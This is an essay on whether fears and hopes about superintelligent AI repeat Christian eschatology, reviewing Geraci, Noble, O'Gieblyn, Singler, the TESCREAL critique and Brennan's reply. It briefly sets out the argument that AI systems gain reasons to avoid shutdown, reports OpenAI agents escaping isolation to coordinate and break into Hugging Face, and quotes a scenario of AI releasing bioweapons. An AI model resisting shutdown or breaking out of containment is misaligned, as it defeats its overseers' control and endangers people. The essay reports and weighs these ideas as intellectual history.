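# Does Thinking About AI Risk Repeat Christian Eschatology? The Religious-Origins Critique and Its Critics

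## What does the religious-origins critique claim?

The religious-origins critique claims that modern ideas about superintelligent AI descend from, or at least repeat, Christian teaching about the end of the world. Most people encounter it as a list of equivalences. Superintelligence, a machine that far outthinks every human, is God. The singularity (the supposed point at which machine intelligence passes ours and change becomes too fast to foresee) is the Rapture, when many evangelical Protestants believe Christ will lift the faithful to heaven. Extinction by AI is Judgement Day. Mind uploading, copying a person's mind into a computer, is the resurrection of the dead.

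Émile Torres is a philosopher who left evangelical Christianity for transhumanism and later left that too. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (May 2026), Torres links the singularity with the Rapture and AI catastrophe with the last judgement. They compare resurrection to cryonics rather than uploading, since people who die too soon can be frozen until technology improves. Torres intends the comparison as a criticism of the people it describes. They use "secular religion" for seven movements that they and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru labelled TESCREAL in 2023. Fauria (2025) notes in *AI apocalypse?* that Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and technology, had already written a book on the comparison in 2010.

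### Three words from the study of religion

Eschatology is teaching about the end of history, judgement, and the final fate of humanity. Other religions have eschatologies too. The online Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements (CDAMM) lists a Day of Judgement in early Islam, Hindu cycles of destruction and remaking, and a Buddhist age of decline before the next Buddha arrives.

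The word "apocalypse" has two senses, and much of the quarrel about AI comes from confusing them. The Greek *apokalypsis* means "revelation". In early Jewish and Christian texts, God or a heavenly being reveals to a human seer what is coming, typically a judgement on the wicked followed by a new and just world. The first readers found this encouraging. Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature, told Fauria that the word was not negative in the ancient world and that we have since changed its meaning completely. In everyday speech, an apocalypse is now any vast catastrophe, and the word no longer implies a revelation or a better world to follow.

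So a forecast that AI will kill everyone is "apocalyptic" in the everyday sense simply because of what it forecasts. That is a fact about English, and nothing about Christianity follows from it. Even the scholars' definition is wide. The editors of CDAMM count belief in the "impending or possible destruction of the world", and they mention Cold War writing and climate reporting as relatives. (They do put religious cases first, and they want secular ones mainly where a religious theme is at work underneath.)

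Millenarianism is belief in an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world into a perfect state. The name comes from the thousand years in the book of Revelation when Christ reigns with the risen martyrs, but scholars now also apply it to secular movements. CenSAMM's dictionary entry *Millenarianism* (2021) describes several types that the religion scholar Catherine Wessinger distinguished. Catastrophic millenarians think the present order must perish before the perfect one can come. Progressive millenarians expect to build the perfect order by their own work, usually with divine guidance. Avertive millenarians believe disaster is coming but people can escape it if they respond rightly.

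People who promise abundance from AI fit easily into the progressive type, and people who call for a halt fit easily into the avertive type. This easy fit is a reason for some caution, because the types together cover most ways of expecting a very large change. CenSAMM also notes that liberal political writers have used millenarian language to discredit rivals on the left and the right as fanatics. "Millenarian" is therefore both a scholarly term and an insult, and it isn't always clear which a critic intends.

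### The rationalists and their neighbours

The critique most often targets the rationalists, a community that formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, and that has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the related effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson were the main writers on the group blog Overcoming Bias from November 2006, and in March 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts there to seed a new site, LessWrong. Its declared subject was how to reason well. Posting declined after 2013, and a full-time team relaunched the site in 2017. Critics, including Johnson (2026) in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, still tend to describe LessWrong as Yudkowsky's own blog.

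The community was thinking about AI early on. Yudkowsky started out as an enthusiast, writing in 2000 that the singularity was a good thing and that people should help bring it about, but in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Effective altruism is a neighbouring movement. Singal, who says he donates to it, describes it in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* as an attempt to apply rationalist principles to charity. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of the present, grew out of effective altruism. Transhumanism is decades older than either. Its adherents hold that humans should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and eugenicist, popularised the word in 1957. Many people belong to two or three of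 these groups, but a person can give to malaria charities on an effective altruist's advice and have no view about AI, so any claim that they all share a belief needs checking.

### The argument under the imagery

People who worry about AI do have an argument, and it fits into four lines:

1. People may build AI systems far more capable than human beings.
2. Capability does not guarantee good goals. A system can be superb at getting what it aims at, whatever that is.
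3. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and to avoid shutdown, because resources help with nearly every task and a machine that someone has switched off finishes none.
4. So humans could lose control of such systems, and could die as a result.

The standard example is a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. As Singal says, malice is not necessary. The machine turns people into paperclips, along with everything else, because they are made of material it can use.

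Each line of argument has opponents. The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the first. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to machines, that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that all of them have to learn about the world by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he says, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will surpass humans. This answers the complaint that people worried about AI believe in omniscience. But Alexander assumes that the series will continue, and he leaves open when it will surpass humans and how much a more intelligent machine could do without running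 slow experiments.

The second and third lines now have an example other than paperclips. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents, which the company thought it had isolated from one another, found ways to coordinate and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Singal treats the break-in as a small, real case of single-minded pursuit of a task, which seems fair. It is much weaker evidence that a future system would keep pursuing its goals despite everyone's efforts to stop it.

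The conclusion is only a "could", and anyone who wants a probability or a date needs further premises. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. He also quotes *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. A reader can accept all four lines and still think that these odds and this scenario are guesswork.

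The four lines do not refer to God, a saved remnant or a purpose in history. A critic who wants to connect them with Revelation has to say where the connection lies. It may lie in why some people find the first line so easy to believe, or in the stories they tell about what happens after the fourth.

### Resemblance, descent, debunking

Here is an invented sentence, of a kind that anyone who follows the debate will recognise:

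> The singularity is the Rapture for engineers; they got it from Sunday school; so nobody needs to lose sleep over it.

The sentence contains three claims, though it reads as one thought. The opening words are a resemblance claim, that two sets of ideas share features, whatever their history. "They got it from Sunday school" is a descent claim, that one set of ideas came from the other. Everything after "so" is a debunking claim, that the origin of a belief removes or weakens the reasons for holding it. A writer can make all three claims without offering any evidence for the second, and few readers will object if the comparison is funny enough.

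To establish resemblance, a critic compares the texts and records the differences as well as the similarities. Fixing the list of features beforehand helps, because any two large stories about the future will have something in common. Testing the list on a case that nobody suspects of being religious also helps. The SSRC, an American research council, has published a template of the apocalyptic story, which runs through crisis and rescue to utopia. One of its secular examples is scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Although this example fits the template, worrying about an asteroid doesn't make an astronomer religious, because asteroids do hit planets.

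Showing descent takes a different, historical kind of evidence: who read what and when, whom they cite, and what they remember of their childhoods. Shared features support descent only if they are so peculiar that two people would hardly have thought of them separately. The critic also has to address several rival ancestors. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, grants that many elements of today's scientific doom-talk are plainly Christian, but denies that such talk depends on Christianity, since the ancient Stoics already expected worlds to end in catastrophe again and again and drew that expectation from their study of the planets. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* proposes literary ancestors: *Frankenstein*, Samuel Butler's chapters on machines in *Erewhon*, and Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which factory-made workers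 rebel and exterminate humanity. These ancestries can be true alongside the Christian one, and *Frankenstein* itself draws a fair amount on Genesis.

Debunking requires the most proof. A critic has to show that whatever produced the belief had no connection with whether it is true, and that the people who hold it today have no other good reasons for it. Proof of descent establishes the first point at best, and philosophers call stopping there the genetic fallacy. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Thomas Moynihan calls this general kind of argument "genealogical undermining". He accepts the resemblance and much of the inheritance, but still regards the risks from AI as very real. The *Prospect* essay, by contrast, traces the extinction story to novels and a play rather than to religion, and still rejects it.

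Real examples of the slide are seldom as neat as the invented one. Elon Musk told an interviewer that money won't matter in 2036. Sam Kahn, in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, first considered this as a forecast, then concluded that it was a religious vision and not an economic prediction. It could be both. A claim about 2036 is a prediction whatever the speaker's motives, and people can check it that year. A column in The Irish Times (2025) likens belief in human-level AI to the Christian Rapture and says that the apocalypse, if one comes, will be the collapse of an economy overinvested in a few AI companies. The columnist may well be right about the companies, but that case rests on their lack of profits, and the comparison to the Rapture adds no evidence for it.

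Other critics recognize that a movement's character doesn't settle whether its claims about AI are true. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* finds the popular versions of these movements absurd but refuses to infer that AI is fine. In SSRC's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, observes that Torres uses "secular religion" to arouse suspicion. She would keep the term but use it as a guide to where scholars should look. In her usage, a person could belong to a secular religion and still be right.

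### Optimists, pessimists and a subculture

Critics also differ about whom they are describing. Some mean the optimists who expect something close to paradise. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author, expects humans to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045, and when Fauria asked whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes. Others mean the pessimists who expect extinction, such as Yudkowsky or Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 renewed the debate.

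Still others focus on a community's habits. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in a newspaper column, which Singal quotes, that rationalists have always talked about AI in apocalyptic tones, so their tone now is no sign that they have seen something the rest of us haven't. Singal treats this as an example of the "Weirdo Argument" and dismisses it a little too quickly. If I trust a forecast only because insiders sound frightened, it matters that they have always sounded that way. But Newport's point does not affect the three premises or the step from them to the conclusion, because none of these depends on anyone's tone.

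Many critics group the hopeful and the fearful together. Johnson describes rationalists of both kinds as an eschatological movement awaiting a "Machine God". The historian Nils Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, complained to him that in this kind of talk AI either brings heaven on earth or kills us all, with nothing in between. The critics have a point, because both camps usually expect machines to surpass us and the world to change beyond recognition when they do. But that shared expectation falls short of a shared faith, since people with opposed aims can agree about what a technology could do.

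The choice of target matters because evidence about one does not carry over to another. Kurzweil's "yes" is good evidence about Kurzweil but poor evidence about Geoffrey Hinton, who spent decades building neural networks before he began warning about them. The worry has also spread well beyond LessWrong. Skai's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek commentary on AI and religion, cites a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 AI researchers in which about half regarded a catastrophe for humanity as a real possibility. The survey figure does not show where those researchers picked up the worry, and some may have got it from LessWrong.

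Do today's hopes and fears about superintelligent machines repeat Christian eschatology? Did they come from it? If they did, does that give anyone less reason to believe that humans could lose control of such machines?

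## What did scholars of religion find in books about AI?

The most detailed comparison is by Robert Geraci, who taught religious studies at Manhattan College in New York. He found that popular books about robots promised much the same thing as ancient Jewish and Christian visions of the end, an escape from failing bodies into a better world that would come soon and last forever. Geraci made the comparison in a 2008 journal article, *Apocalyptic AI*, and in a 2010 book with the same main title. The title can mislead, because the robots in his main sources don't kill anyone, and he uses "apocalyptic" as scholars do, to include the better world that follows the end.

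Geraci compared two sets of texts. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) lists both. The ancient set consists of 1 Enoch, a Jewish collection of visions; 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra, Jewish works from the decades after Rome destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem; Paul's letters; and Revelation. The modern set centres on four popular science books: *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by Ray Kurzweil. Geraci draws further support from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the engineer Kevin Warwick and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, and to a lesser extent from David Levy, who writes about robots. For the book, Geraci also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of Second Life, an online virtual world.

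He chose popular books because they shape what the public, companies and governments expect of robots. Research papers would have been a poor source because, by his own account, most Western robotics research doesn't depend on these promises. So his thesis concerns a handful of authors and their readers, not the whole field of AI.

### Six parallels

Geraci's list has varied over the years. In 2008 he named three elements: alienation within the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings to live there in purified bodies. The 2010 article also emphasizes the timing and the resurrection of the dead. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) list four elements, starting with a divided universe. Counted separately, the elements in these three works come to six.

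Ancient apocalypses divide everything into opposing pairs, such as this world and the next, earth and heaven, and children of light and children of darkness. Moravec and Kurzweil divide mind from body, treating software as good and flesh as bad. Geraci, in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an extract from a later book, adds that most apocalyptic believers objected only to the bodies that sinful humanity now inhabits, not to bodies as such. The ancient writers were therefore dividing good from evil rather than mind from body.

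People on the wrong side of the split feel that they don't belong there. The oppressed in 1 Enoch complain, "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail," and say that sinners have devoured them and laid a heavy yoke on them. Moravec blames the design of the human brain rather than an oppressor. He complains that we learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think in, and for him the worst thing about death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function".

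Revelation presents relief as certain and close. It opens by promising to show what "must soon take place", "must" because God has fixed the plan and "soon" because the reader won't have long to wait. Moravec and Kurzweil also present relief as certain and close, but they don't rely on God to bring it about. Moravec extrapolates Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil treats Moore's Law as one case of a broader Law of Accelerating Returns, under which orderly systems such as human culture have to grow exponentially. De Garis suggests that the rise of supremely intelligent machines may follow from the laws of physics.

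Then a new world replaces the old one. Geraci reads Isaiah's "new heavens and a new earth" as a metaphor that was later taken literally in 1 Enoch and Revelation. In the robot books, the new world is an expanding cyberspace. Moravec expects thinking machines to spread across the cosmos and leave behind a "subtler world, with less action and even more thought". Kurzweil says the universe will wake up.

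Geraci also finds a match in the order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the old earth passes away and the New Jerusalem appears. In Moravec, robots first give humans a life of "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden, and people leave biology behind only afterwards. Geraci and Robinson call the influence obvious. This is the most unusual of the shared features, and so the best candidate for evidence that the AI story came from the Christian one, but it has a more ordinary explanation. Anyone who expects machines to improve steadily will expect a period when they are good enough to do our work but not yet good enough to replace us.

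Paul, Moravec and Kurzweil all hold that people cannot enter the new world in their present bodies. *The Coming Kingdom*, a blog post on Geraci's thesis (Bishop 2021), quotes Paul telling the Corinthians that flesh and blood cannot inherit the Kingdom. Paul expected immortal, glorified bodies instead. Moravec and Kurzweil expect us to copy our minds out of our brains, first into robots and later into simulated surroundings where, as Kurzweil puts it, "a virtual body will do just fine". In their account, copying makes people immortal because an accident can destroy one copy of a mind and leave the others.

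The parallel extends to the resurrection of the dead. Paul also told the Corinthians that the dead would rise imperishable. Moravec thinks that minds with enough computing power could simulate dead people so closely that the replicas would be as good as the originals. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn describes a documentary scene in which Kurzweil stands in a storage unit among boxes of his father's photographs, letters and financial papers, and says that he plans to bring his father back.

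Geraci admits that not all of his authors fit the pattern. Warwick expects people to keep their bodies and become cyborgs, with computers added to their brains. Levy never makes clear whether humans will upload their minds or become cyborgs, though he has expressed sympathy for Moravec and Kurzweil. Much of the argument therefore depends on Moravec and Kurzweil, who are not independent cases. *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci's 2018 essay, describes Kurzweil as Moravec's populariser, who adopted his view of the future and championed it. A parallel found in both men is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than a parallel found in one.

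### From "parallels" to "result"

Even so, the resemblance is real, at least for these books. But Geraci also claims that the AI beliefs descend from the religious ones. In the body of the 2010 article, he explains his label by citing "close structural and ideological parallels" with Jewish and Christian movements. In the abstract, he calls the same beliefs "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". That causal claim needs historical evidence, and elsewhere he writes as if somebody has already supplied it. In 2008 he says that the AI authors "absorbed" the categories of the older theology, and in 2019 that they "borrow their structure" from it.

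"Result" could mean several things here. Moravec and Kurzweil might hold their beliefs because a Christian culture shaped their thinking. Or they might have reached those beliefs another way and used Christian themes to promote them, which is roughly what Geraci describes when he writes that they use themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority. Or readers might have taken to the books because the story felt familiar. The ideas themselves come from Christianity only if Moravec and Kurzweil, or the people they learned them from, got them from Christian culture.

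Geraci's best evidence about the authors is their own language. Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and refers to the need for a new religion, and de Garis writes about robotic gods. Geraci credits them with intellectual honesty for this, and their language does show that they saw the likeness to religion and didn't mind it. But any English speaker might use the word "spiritual" to describe something very large, and Kurzweil's call for a new religion may mean that he has no use for the old one.

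Moravec's stated reasons for believing in uploading are biological and don't depend on Paul. As The Anarchist Library's *Pattern Identity* summarises his argument, we eat and excrete, and new cells replace old ones, yet the person carries on, so a person must be a pattern and not particular matter. If that is right, the pattern could presumably run on a machine. The argument may fail, and it may rationalise something he wanted to believe anyway.

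Moravec's influences don't lead straight back to Revelation either. Geraci names Arthur C. Clarke and other science fiction authors among them, and Moravec's first publication on uploading appeared in 1978 in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine. Geraci could reply that science fiction had already absorbed the same religious hopes. Perhaps it had, but someone would have to show that for Clarke, which adds a step to the argument. Moravec himself could best explain what influenced him, but he once told Geraci by email that building the future left him no time to discuss it.

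Geraci concedes at the end of the 2010 article that nobody could have predicted from a study of ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots. He thinks we can still see, looking back, how the wish arose from it. Hindsight is weak evidence that one idea came from another, because almost any modern idea has something in the Bible that looks like its source.

Much of that article is about the books' readers. Geraci cites a survey, which a robotics website helped to promote, in which 30 per cent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. In 2007 the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress released a report that referred to Kurzweil and discussed the singularity. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for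 engineers, published a special report on the singularity. Most of the contributors thought the singularity was very distant or impossible, but Geraci takes the report as a sign that engineers considered the subject worth arguing about.

The books clearly spread, but it is harder to say whether Christianity helped them do so. The natural test would be whether Christians and former Christians were more receptive to them than other people were. Geraci contrasts the West with Japan but doesn't make this comparison among Western readers.

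### A historian, a memoirist and an anthropologist

Geraci's comparison leaves out the roughly nineteen centuries between Revelation and 1988. The historian David Noble had already tried to cover that period with textual evidence in *The Religion of Technology*, a book from the 1990s that works forward from older Christian hopes of restoring Adam's lost perfection to modern engineering. The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* quotes his thesis that modern technology and religion "have evolved together". In his chapter on AI, Noble looks at figures from the Victorian logician George Boole through Alan Turing to Minsky and Moravec, and finds that a longing for godlike, disembodied intelligence, as a step towards personal immortality, often inspired the research.

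Noble does look at particular people chronologically, but only one of his eleven chapters is about AI. Others deal with atomic weapons, space flight and genetic engineering. If the same inheritance lies behind all of these, it can't explain much about why anyone came to believe in uploading in particular. It also doesn't determine whether a technology works, since atomic weapons work regardless of what their makers hoped for.

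Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, argues for a narrower ancestry than Geraci does. Ali, who lectures in computing at the Open University in Britain, accepts Geraci's account of the split between mind and body but objects to the "our" in his phrase "our traditionally religious concerns". Ali describes the people who hold these hopes as predominantly white, male and Western, and he ties their ideas to the history of Christendom and its wars with Islam. He points to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who identified Saladin as an Antichrist figure, and to Columbus, who held Joachim's views and saw himself as committed to liberating Jerusalem. Noble had discussed both men, and Ali faults Geraci for leaving Joachim out. A history that runs through named people is easier to check than a general "Judaeo-Christian" influence, but this one still needs a link from Columbus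 to AI researchers at Carnegie Mellon.

O'Gieblyn's evidence is autobiographical. In *God in the Machine*, she recalls reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2006, a few years after she dropped out of Bible school and stopped believing in God. In a passage from her essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, she compares Kurzweil with the theologians who had taught her. Like them, he had a grand narrative of history. He divided all of evolution into epochs and expected the singularity soon. She told WNYC Studios in *The Fraught Promise of Salvation Through Technology* that transhumanism became something of an obsession for her.

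O'Gieblyn's story is good evidence that one faith can replace another in a person's life, and Torres, who also went from evangelical Christianity to transhumanism, is a second case. But both adopted ideas that other people had worked out, so their stories can't tell us how Kurzweil arrived at his epochs. When O'Gieblyn explained transhumanism's origins to The Nation (2024), she gave the usual account, that it grew out of a small subculture of West Coast futurists in the 1980s and 1990s. An essay on The Immanent Frame, a site for scholars of religion, also looks to California, tracing Silicon Valley's mythology to the counterculture of the *Whole Earth Catalog* and the Esalen Institute. The people in that counterculture were spiritual seekers, but many of them wanted nothing that O'Gieblyn's teachers would have recognised as Christian.

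The anthropologist Beth Singler studied people instead of books. She attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, where speakers looked forward to the end of suffering and death, and followed discussions on LessWrong, where she also found dread. Geraci and Robinson report her argument that anxiety lies at the root of both the hope and the fear. At the conference, she suggested that the group's search for an ultimate ground of goodness sounded rather like talk about God, and the participants strongly denied it. Their denial doesn't refute her, since people can inherit ideas without knowing it, but it does mean that the religious reading came from her rather than the participants. Kurzweil, by contrast, gives his own ideas a religious reading.

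Singler's later work with the psychologist Fraser Watts is less convincing on this point. *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) suggests that AI can be viewed as a millenarian project because its ultimate goal, a machine equal to human intelligence, always seems to lie in the future. Practical fusion power has also seemed to lie in the future for decades, but fusion research isn't usually called millenarian for that reason.

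This evidence makes it likely that a Christian culture made certain hopes available to Moravec and Kurzweil. It is still unproven that they took those hopes from that culture, so "result" is too strong a word for the connection.

### What Geraci left open

In his 2010 article, Geraci writes that the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they help to structure public discussion of robots and give people reasons to fund them. He doesn't judge whether the forecasts are right, so the article isn't evidence that superintelligence is a fantasy.

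Geraci was less careful in 2018. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he writes that the parallels do "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He then partly retracts this, because Moravec and Kurzweil can at least point to measurable progress, which he finds more promising than a vision in the night. He also objects that exponential growth can't go on for long, resources run short, and trend lines miss surprises. These objections are better because they don't depend on any parallel with religion. But they reflect the AI of 2018, and one of his examples is Google's software for suggesting quick replies to emails. His doubts about uploading have aged better than his doubts about how capable machines would become.

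The books Geraci studied are also overwhelmingly hopeful. Moravec thought badly behaved machines were a commercial problem that would solve itself, since "antisocial software would sell poorly" and manufacturers would soon stop making it. People who worry about losing control of AI believe something close to the opposite. Some of Geraci's material was darker. Bishop reports that Warwick imagined a 2050 in which machines might rule the planet and use humans as slaves, and de Garis wrote a book about a future war over whether to build godlike machines. In the 2010 article, though, Geraci uses both men mainly to support a story about salvation.

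Geraci says that Hollywood films in which the world ends and no new and better one follows are more correctly called "eschatological" than "apocalyptic". By that definition, a forecast that AI will kill everyone isn't apocalyptic either, so a critic who wants to extend Geraci's thesis to the people who make such forecasts will need an argument that Geraci didn't supply.

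## How did the critique come to be aimed at people who fear AI?

For years, people who compared AI with Christianity were mostly making fun of optimists. Their favourite phrase was "the rapture of the nerds", which writers usually credit to Ken MacLeod, a Scottish science fiction author. In his 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, a character mocks the Outwarders, people who have made themselves posthuman. In *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, a review of the novel, Shalizi gives the wording as "the Rapture for nerds" and applies it to the singularity.

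MacLeod may not have coined the phrase. The novelists Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross used it as a book title, and Doctorow says in Craphound's *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004) that they "nicked" it from MacLeod. But in The WELL's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion of their book, Stross recalled MacLeod saying that he had picked it up elsewhere, though Stross couldn't remember where. Nobody in the discussion could name a use earlier than 1998.

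The joke works because the faithful escape in the Rapture, and someone who hopes to upload their mind before their body fails is hoping for a similar escape. Stross said that going up to "AI heaven" would be "kind of cool". Someone who expects a machine to kill everybody has no such hope, so the joke doesn't fit them. Jon Lebkowsky, another participant in the discussion, did mention the fear that a superintelligence would stomp on us like bugs, but he treated it as a different way for the singularity to turn out. To extend the critique to people who fear AI, critics had to argue that the hope and the fear belong together.

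### Seven movements in one bundle

Torres and Gebru supplied that argument. Torres explained their acronym, TESCREAL, in a June 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in *First Monday* in 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, roughly in order of appearance. Extropianism became the first organised transhumanist movement around 1990. Singularitarians expect the singularity to bring about a technological paradise, and cosmists look forward to merging with machines and spreading through space. Torres regards all three as variations on transhumanism.

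Gebru and Torres wanted to know why companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do more or less any intellectual task. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profits but thinks ideology is just as important. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, lists four properties that Gebru and Torres find across the seven movements: a common history with overlapping membership, an eschatology, the discriminatory attitudes of the old eugenics movement, and great influence, much of it funded by billionaires.

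The overlap in membership is the easiest to document. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote about superintelligence and existential risk, both took part in the early extropian movement. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, also co-founded two institutes that study existential risk. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was "critical in the decision" to start the company. Torres compares the movements to towns that have sprawled into one another, leaving no clear borders.

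Gebru and Torres describe the AI utopia and the AI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". If an AGI has the right goals, it will solve all our problems, and if it doesn't, the default outcome is doom. In the Truthdig article, Torres argues that the fear of AI arose among people who believed in this utopia. The movement first wanted AGI as the quickest route to paradise, but as AGI seemed to get closer, some members began to worry that it would instead destroy humanity, and the paradise with it.

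Geraci's thesis lacked this argument, which fits some people well. Yudkowsky went from welcoming the singularity to dreading it. When someone asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that as long as enough survived to rebuild, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Someone who cared only about people now alive would hardly have answered that way. Torres also describes a longtermist view in which eight billion deaths would be the smaller part of the loss, because trillions of future people would never be born.

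But a person can fear those eight billion deaths without expecting a paradise, and Torres is the clearest example. They told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the AGI race is one in which our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Torres has given up transhumanism and regards its utopia as a mirage, yet still expects the attempt to reach it to end in human extinction. Others can also fear AI without believing in that utopia, so a critic can't infer the belief from the fear alone.

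Torres also defines "TESCREAList" inconsistently within one article, first as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies and later as anyone linked to more than one. The second definition is broad enough to include people who have no opinion about superintelligence.

### A genealogy that runs through eugenics

In their abstract, Gebru and Torres trace the thinking behind AGI to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", and this, rather than a link to Christianity, is the paper's main claim about ancestry. They divide the tradition into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the decades after Darwin, and its followers wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the possibility of changing people within a single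 generation. Eugenicists, including Julian Huxley, developed transhumanism. Gebru and Torres connect the other six movements in the bundle to it, and so trace all seven to eugenics.

Eschatology, by contrast, appears in the paper as something the seven movements share with religion, which is a claim about resemblance. Torres does suggest an origin for the resemblance in the Truthdig article, where some twentieth-century atheists miss the meaning and hope that religion had given people and so invent a "new, secular religion" with its own heaven and resurrection. But one thing can replace another without descending from it, as when someone gives up tea for coffee. The atheists may have modelled their substitute on the religion they had lost, as Torres's own life suggests some people do, but a critic would need to name them and show what they copied.

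Torres has also applied the word "religion" to different things. In the 2023 article, it refers to transhumanism. On DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, longtermism is the "disturbing secular religion". By the 2026 interview, the word covers the whole bundle. The features that look most religious, eternal life and the revival of the frozen dead, come from transhumanism, and some people in the other movements want neither. Patheos' *TESCREAL* (2026), a blog post based on Wikipedia, goes further and says that a fear of human extinction ties the seven movements together and makes them eschatological. It leaves out the paradise that was central to Torres's account.

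### Brennan's reply

The fullest reply came from the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan begins by conceding that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen share assumptions on which their disagreement about AI depends. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will kill people whom AI could have saved. But both assume, for instance, that human minds aren't special, that the future will get very strange very quickly, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan thinks outsiders need to be told about these assumptions, because people in Silicon Valley often don't notice that they hold them.

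Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would notice how much they agreed on, such as voting and the right to criticise the government. You could explain this to the peasant as "liberal democracy", but you wouldn't conclude that the two parties want the same things. Similarly, an effective altruist may find the arguments about AI convincing and still reject transhumanism. Brennan adds that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

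That seems right to me about individuals. Gebru and Torres have a partial answer. Jaiswal reports that they accept that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views, and claim only that the views drive the race. That claim about influence may well hold up, but we can't infer from it what a particular worried researcher believes.

Brennan is less convincing about religion. They point out that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and joke that they are all for religion if working together for a better world makes a community religious. Wanting a purpose isn't unique to religion, but Brennan admits in a footnote that a religious humanist wrote the manifesto, which makes it an awkward example. Torres's comparison also includes immortality, resurrection and a paradise without suffering, which Brennan's point about atheists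 doesn't explain.

Torres portrays longtermists as so attached to a far-off paradise that they would sacrifice living people for it. Brennan answers that worried people generally expect advanced AI well before 2100, and that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whatever they think about the distant future, while someone who doesn't will probably worry more about climate change. Brennan concludes that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". That is a little too strong, because longtermists have a reason to care about small risks that other people would ignore. But someone who puts the chance of extinction as high as Alexander does can find it alarming without any theory about future generations.

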